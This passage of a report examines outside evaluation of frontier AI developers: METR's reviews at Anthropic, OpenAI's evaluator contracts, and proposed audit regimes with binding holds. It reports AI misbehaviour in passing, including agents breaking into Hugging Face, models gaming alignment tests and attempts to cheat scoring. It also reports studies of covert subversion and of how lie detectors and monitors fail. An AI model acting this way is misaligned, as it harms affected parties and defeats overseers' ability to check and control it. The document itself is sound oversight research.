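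Stricter rules can also make evaluators more dependent on developers. If a developer decides which testers are secure enough to receive a version without safeguards, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it refused a tester for good reasons or convenient ones. A small nonprofit may struggle to afford the isolated machines and constant monitoring that a large company can provide. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing their security requirements and giving access to any qualified evaluator that meets them.

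## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems or staff. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit such evaluators. By then METR had used non-public information to assess four companies and was a month into an eleven-week review of Anthropic.

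### Why evaluators wanted more than a finished model

An audit at release comes too late for some of the dangers that worry METR, such as agents running inside a developer without anyone's knowledge. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that repeatedly assessing a whole company looks "much more promising" for judging the risk from misaligned models than assessing a single model at its public release.

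Evaluators also learn little from a finished model about why it behaves as it does. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that when a model does well on its developer's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them. The training records are the natural place to look, and only the developer has them.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy methods that work for their competitors. They rarely learn about these methods in private, for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry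 could also help set standards, and readers could tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a somewhat different reason. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it cannot publish all the relevant information, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this material and report evidence and conclusions about risk. Cotra wants the public to depend on the evaluator's judgement as little as possible, but under Anthropic's approach the public has to depend on it wherever the evidence stays secret. In METR's review of the company, the evidence stayed secret on most of the points that mattered.

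### Two earlier investigations

METR first tried a company-wide assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes the terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

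METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to shut down.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on the contracts that let OpenAI review METR's posts about its models. The companies got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor changes in response.

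Other terms were weaker. A company could leave the project at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. The published findings therefore come only from companies that chose to stay, and readers would not know if a fifth developer had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

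METR says it accepted this because it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this need affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but avoiding comparisons gives a company little reward for being more careful than others.

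METR's next investigation was smaller and more urgent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and another researcher spent six days on site at OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists the resulting 26 August report as a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR included an appendix on its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra says a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

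### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to prevent further acceleration. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

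METR received most of the data it asked for, according to its summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training methods, computing power by area of research, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and held about 15 interviews, though these excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a few cases.

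METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believes they knew more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at the company. Working with them was probably the quickest way for METR to learn the subject, but it meant that METR learned much of it from employees of the company it was reviewing.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

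acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR put the acceleration at around two but would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3. It applied the estimate only to well-specified tasks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some disagreement about this.

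Results of this kind depend heavily on the earlier rate. If a score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year afterwards, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9. But if the earlier models were really improving by 13 points a year and the benchmarks failed to capture it, the factor falls to about 1.5.

METR found signs of such a problem. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offered two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two more of METR's caveats. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster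 than on others.

An evaluator limited to Anthropic's released models would have measured a smaller change. The company's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Being able to include unreleased models was the clearest benefit of METR's access. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error, but an acceleration would show up first in the newest models.

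### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

If the contributions simply add up, an acceleration of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the old rate of 1. AI would account for 0.72 of that, and everything else for 0.18. Without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so the share due to AI would have grown since.

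Ruling out compute does not show that AI was responsible, since better ideas or more researchers could also speed things up. The direct evidence came mostly from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster researcher does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

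The two can be far apart. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, which is a speedup of about 1.85. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate even if everyone answered accurately, but they would also be compatible with a much larger or smaller one.

Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people do research and did not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but they described signs that it might soon. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

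### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with this disclosure. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It could also share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

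Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

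METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about the evidence, and that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. This problem is worse because, according to METR, much of the hidden data had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data.

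McCandlish's argument about the roadmap is reasonable, because a list of the techniques that doubled a leading company's progress would be very useful to its competitors. But the argument is strongest when the findings are most alarming, since competitors would most like to copy whatever speeds up AI research most. Anthropic could have the evidence checked without helping a competitor by showing the full report to a second evaluator or a government instead of publishing it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the report.

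The report is a weak test of whether Anthropic would allow an unwelcome conclusion, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors may well like to hear that it is improving its products twice as fast as before. METR's other finding was more awkward for Anthropic because it concerned what the company had told the public in August.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

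Under Anthropic's policy, one way to reach the threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double, with AI plausibly accounting for much of the change. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than a factor of two.

METR could compare this with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's private best guess was slightly under two. It suspected that the guess, if wrong, was too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

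If the true figure was 1.97, the public statement wasn't false, but someone who read only that statement would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than its own staff believed. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

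METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably already been reached.

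METR's own estimate can't settle whether the true value is above the threshold of two, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody can measure the value precisely enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Anthropic's policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic. METR could still say publicly that it found the company's position doubtful, which readers could not have learned from the August report alone.

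McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say that a threshold had been crossed. He promised a report in the coming weeks on how fast AI was progressing inside Anthropic and where the company stood against its policy. There is little evidence that Anthropic has since declared the threshold crossed, only the secondhand report in November that it had activated part of its policy. Anthropic's pause of 30 November came 25 days after METR's report, but it does not amount to an admission that the threshold was crossed, and it is unclear whether METR's findings influenced it.

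METR's reviews had already led to changes in a smaller matter. When METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report, it published both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. An outside reviewer can therefore get a company to correct its account of a risk, even if the reviewer has no say in how the company handles that risk.

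### The September pledges and the contracts that followed

Amodei pledged on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. SE Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's pledge in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*.

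Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. McCandlish says this is separate from the eleven-week review, which began earlier and had different terms. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*.

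Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Anthropic also has an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

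OpenAI signed contracts on 16 November with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz went through the terms in a separate post. The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access to systems and staff | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At Anthropic** | | | | | |
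| METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Close to that of an employee on a risk team; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | None; free model use | No veto over findings; narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public |
| Accenture's Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Not given | More limited than METR's | Not given | More limited than METR's |
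| SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Not given | Lowest tier | Not given | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| **At OpenAI** | | | | | |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | Not given | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
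| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | None | Not given |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Not given | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
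| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by examining model internals | Not given | Researchers embedded with OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Not given | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

METR's position at Anthropic is close to what Amodei described, but the OpenAI contracts are much narrower than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that the contracts are short pilots, and that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI presented the contracts as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

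The projects are worth doing. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. An evaluator with only the finished model could not check most of these claims, because they concern training and internal use. Transluce will study the tests OpenAI relies on, because a model can easily pass a test that leaves out the dangerous situations. In the planned second stage, Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses the results to decide on releases.

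METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to study internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment of one training run, though METR can set its own priorities within that. The two have tentatively agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the contracts reasonable as a first step.

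### The dispute over publication

The terms came out of hard negotiations. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One source said Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the issue kept coming up because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can also be what a company regards as vital intellectual property.

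On 14 October METR said it wanted developers to offer private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, terms of access and other limits of its work.

Under the new contract, Anthropic can redact only narrowly defined categories of information, whereas in the eleven-week review it could remove anything non-public. November's heavy redactions therefore don't show that the new terms have failed. But if the permitted categories include training methods and computing power, which Anthropic describes as commercially sensitive, METR's first report under the new contract could be much like the earlier one.

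Under an unusual restriction in its terms with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story. But employees are often the only people who know about a problem before it is recorded. In such cases OpenAI can keep the facts out of the report, and readers would learn only that Apollo had asked about something and OpenAI had declined to confirm it.

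### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

All three publicly criticised the new contracts as a retreat from Altman's pledge, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

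OpenAI says it developed its procedures with advice from the evaluators, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also says that norms for this work "have yet to be standardized". It published the procedures partly to encourage discussion of what those norms should be.

The lack of a standard explains why two companies might design their contracts differently. It is a weaker defence against the charge of breaking a promise, because Altman had accepted a fairly specific description of the access. Anthropic had also given METR roughly that kind of access a month earlier, without waiting for the industry to agree on norms. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it needs to start small after a summer of security incidents, and it may still expand a pilot into the access Altman promised.

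The dismissals may matter more than the wording of the contracts. If the researchers did break confidentiality rules, OpenAI was entitled to act. But remaining employees cannot easily tell how candid they can be with an evaluator without being fired, so the cautious response is to say less. If staff are afraid to talk, an evaluator whose main advantage is being able to talk to them loses much of that advantage. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what employees may tell evaluators without risking their jobs.

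### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this alone is a concern. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire is less clearly independent of OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may be very useful for safety, but a company that helps debug a training run is a poor choice to judge whether the run was safe.

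SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the same criticism of METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

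Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its reports on Anthropic. In November METR told the public that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and might already have crossed its own threshold, so it is hard to believe that social ties make METR useless as a critic. METR's admission that relationships affected what it wrote in the Frontier Risk Report still counts against it. Friendship probably influences METR less than the need to be invited back. METR takes no payment, but a company can still punish it by ending the access its work depends on.

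The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. Those supervisors represent a government and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there.

### Whether an evaluator can delay a release

METR can publish a finding that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate, and Apollo can do the same at OpenAI within the limits of its contract, but none of the terms that the companies and evaluators have described lets an evaluator delay a release.

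A public warning would put some pressure on the companies if it came in time. METR's staff at Anthropic could notice a problem while a model is still in training and raise it with the people responsible, which an evaluator who first receives a checkpoint a few weeks before launch could not do. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would run until about March 2027 if they began when the contract was signed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month it signed the contracts, which did not require it to wait for the results.

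## Proposals for a standing audit regime with binding holds

None of the arrangements inside Anthropic and OpenAI lets an evaluator stop a release. A standing regime would set the terms of every audit in advance and keep failed models off the market whether or not their developers agreed. Researchers have worked out parts of such a regime in separate papers, and these parts fit together fairly well up to the auditor's verdict but much less well after it.

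### What a reader can conclude at each level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The level measures the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety, so an audit with a high AAL could find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
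|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
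| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model, process and decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

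The biggest practical change comes between AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and AAL-2, where it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. An AAL-2 auditor must also confirm that the version it tested is the one customers get. Under that rule, UK AISI could not have certified GPT-5.5's launch safeguards by testing the version with the configuration issue.

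Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes but would probably miss deliberate fraud. This matters more when a failed audit can cancel a product, because the developer then has much more to gain from deceiving the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought early investment might make both levels possible during 2027.

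Proponents also want auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of the flagship product can still give a misleading picture of the developer if a preview for partners or an internal research model has weaker controls.

### How much access a verdict needs

An evaluator's access has three parts: what it can do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how long it has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) combine these into three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. These levels describe what an evaluator has to work with, whereas the AALs describe how much confidence the evaluation provides.

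| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions to several versions, including a helpful-only one; written reasoning; filters on or off | Outline of the training data; the system prompt; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, and the probability the model gives to each possible next token | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
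| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal activity and to the filters | Also complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Suppose a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but one who can read the model's probabilities can measure how likely that answer is. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

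The access carries risks for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only copy in a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, and giving each evaluator only what its task requires.

A binding hold makes release depend on the audit's result, so it calls for AL3. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted that kind of access on a closed commercial model. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach, and a regime that began soon would probably have to start there and treat a pass more cautiously than one at AL3. Even AL1 would give outside evaluators more time than the roughly one week they had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

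### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers resist giving auditors deep access, so it would help to know whether more tests can make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the probes' access to the audited model's internals (*ℓ*), the number of queries (*n*) and the size of the probe (*p*). For each combination they recorded the best audit quality, P(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). If a probe with low access and many queries scores as well as one with high access and few queries, the extra queries have made up for the lower access.

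They tried three tasks. Data and computing power mattered most in the first, and access mattered most in the other two.

The probes first estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. For this task, more queries and larger probes helped much more than greater access. The average error fell by up to 0.10 with more queries and by at most 0.03 with more access. This makes sense because the unfairness is in the outputs, which every auditor can see.

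In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the model's final prediction could do no better than chance, however much data they had. They improved as they were given more of the model's internals.

In the last task, the probes had to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the lack of access, though it did for one of the four models, Mistral.

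Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, but that how much of one makes up for another depends on the task. Charnock and colleagues come close to the opposite view, that the aspects of access do not substitute for one another. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Charnock and colleagues compare access with information and time, not with queries and computing power. Their main example is also a hidden backdoor, which is hard to find from outputs alone. The task with the dishonest developer gave much the same result.

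That result is also the most relevant to binding holds, since a developer that wants to avoid a hold has a reason to show the auditor something other than its real model. But it came from 1,500 very small classifiers, and the researchers had chosen the false responses to be hard to spot. None of the three tasks tested a dangerous capability, so nobody can yet calculate how many extra queries would replace fine-tuning in a test of biology or hacking.

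The lie detectors also did poorly on kinds of lies they had not trained on, a failure that a regime should guard against. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and more data sometimes made this worse. An auditor could honestly report that a detector was nearly perfect when it would miss many of the lies a model told in practice.

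### A procedure from notice to appeal

An audit regime needs consequences for failure. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails an evaluation, several developers pause, not only the one whose model failed. The idea makes most sense when rivals are building similar models, because a dangerous ability found in one may also be present in the others.

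The table puts these proposals into one sequence.

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Source of the rule | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer | Warns the auditor of releases and other major changes | Brundage and colleagues | How far in advance |
| Access | Developer | Gives AL3 access if release depends on the result; an unjustified refusal counts against it | Charnock and colleagues for the level, Brundage and colleagues for refusals | How to provide AL3 securely |
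| Thresholds | Auditor | Records before testing which results count as failure | Brundage and colleagues | Who decides how much danger is acceptable |
| Testing | Auditor | Tests for at least 20 business days with methods it chooses, and with data and computing power suited to the task | Charnock and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues; Goyal and colleagues | How much of each a dangerous-capability test needs |
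| Verdict | Lead auditor | Lets the developer correct errors of fact, then states its conclusion and assurance level | Brundage and colleagues | What follows from an inconclusive result |
| Hold | The developer that failed, and perhaps its rivals | Pauses | Alaga and Schuett, for the joint pause | Who can enforce it on a developer that disagrees |
| Repair | Developer | Acts on the auditor's recommendations | Brundage and colleagues | Whether staff may use the model meanwhile |
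| Retest | Auditor | Reviews any version that has changed in a way that matters | Brundage and colleagues | Which changes matter, and how many attempts a developer gets |
| Publication | Developer and auditor | Publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair; the board gets the full report | Brundage and colleagues | How much evidence the summary must contain |
| Appeal | Arbitrator | Settles disputes without significantly delaying the audit | Brundage and colleagues | Whether the hold stays in force meanwhile |

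The rules for testing are the most complete. Auditors should be free to broaden their investigation as they learn more, and developers should not keep or train on the test questions without the auditor's consent. METR's investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face shows why this freedom is valuable. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved.

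A failing result is hard to define in advance. Any limit on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, would have been useless without a rule for scoring its attempts to cheat. The auditor therefore has to set the scoring rules as well as the limit, and say what it will do if the model behaves unexpectedly.

Who sets the threshold also matters. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors can draw on laws, standards and companies' own commitments, but that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. If each auditor only checks a developer against that developer's own framework, a company with no cyber threshold cannot fail a cyber audit. A common threshold would fix this, and a public authority should probably set it, because how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question.

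Inconclusive results will be common, so the regime needs a rule for them. Anthropic's old policy sensibly required the company to add the stronger safeguards if it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and the company applied this rule to Claude Opus 4. The same rule would have kept GPT-5.5's cyber functions restricted, probably for a few days, until UK AISI had tested the repaired safeguards.

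The largest gap is enforcement, because the assurance paper doesn't give auditors the power to stop a release. If an assumption behind a certificate stops being true, the certificate lapses, but the product can stay on sale. Until governments create formal requirements, Brundage and colleagues rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. They also recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. This would make ignoring a failed audit expensive but still possible, and it would have little effect on a developer with no government customers.

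A developer could bind itself further by signing a contract that forbids it from releasing a failed model and gives another party the right to sue if it does. But it could decline to sign one for its next model, when the hold might matter most, so a dependable hold seems to require a law.

The safer rule would keep the hold in force during an appeal but give the arbitrator a short deadline. If the hold was a mistake, the company loses some days of sales, whereas the harm from a dangerous release may be permanent. Without a deadline, a developer with a harmless model could wait for weeks while officials decided, as Anthropic says it did with Fable 5.

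### How often the verdict would be wrong

A pass can give false assurance, and a simple example shows how much. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of the models submitted are dangerous, that an audit catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and that it wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
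| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are dangerous (about 2.4%), compared with 80 of the 170 that fail (about 47%). Since 10% of all the models are dangerous, a pass cuts the chance that a model is dangerous to about a quarter of that figure, and a failure raises it nearly fivefold.

Suppose that weak elicitation halves the detection rate to 40%. Then 60 dangerous models pass along with the 810 safe ones, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 60 in 870, or about 6.9%, not much below the original 10%. The published verdict would be "pass" at either detection rate.

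This is the best argument for printing the assurance level next to the verdict. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each certificate name the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and lapse when any of these changes in a way that matters. These rules keep readers from trusting a pass for longer, or for more, than the audit justifies. They can't help if the auditor overestimates its ability to find danger, and nobody knows the detection rate of any current audit. An independent body could estimate it by having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, one of the inspection methods Brundage and colleagues suggest.

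Slightly more than half of the holds in the example would fall on safe models. Whether they are still worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let *H* be the harm avoided by holding a dangerous model and *C* the cost of holding a safe one. The holds do more good than harm if

80*H* > 90*C*

so *H* has to be only about 1.1 times *C*. If just 1% of models were dangerous, the audit would correctly fail 8 models and wrongly fail 99, and *H* would have to be more than 12 times *C*. For the kind of harm that safety frameworks describe, even that is a low bar for a hold of a few weeks. It is a much higher bar for an indefinite hold, or for one that covers a whole industry.

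A second audit by a different team would help separate the dangerous models from the safe ones. If its errors were independent of the first audit's, 64 of the 80 dangerous models would fail again, but only 9 of the 90 safe ones. About 88% of the models that failed twice would be dangerous. So it would be reasonable to impose a short hold after one failure and a longer one only after a second.

By the same arithmetic, if a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each audit, a developer who could keep resubmitting it without repairs would have a 67% chance of getting it through within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A retest should therefore require a repair first, and all the results should count, not only the last. Real auditors also share methods and blind spots, so a second auditor's opinion would be worth somewhat less than calculated here.

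### The developer that holds alone

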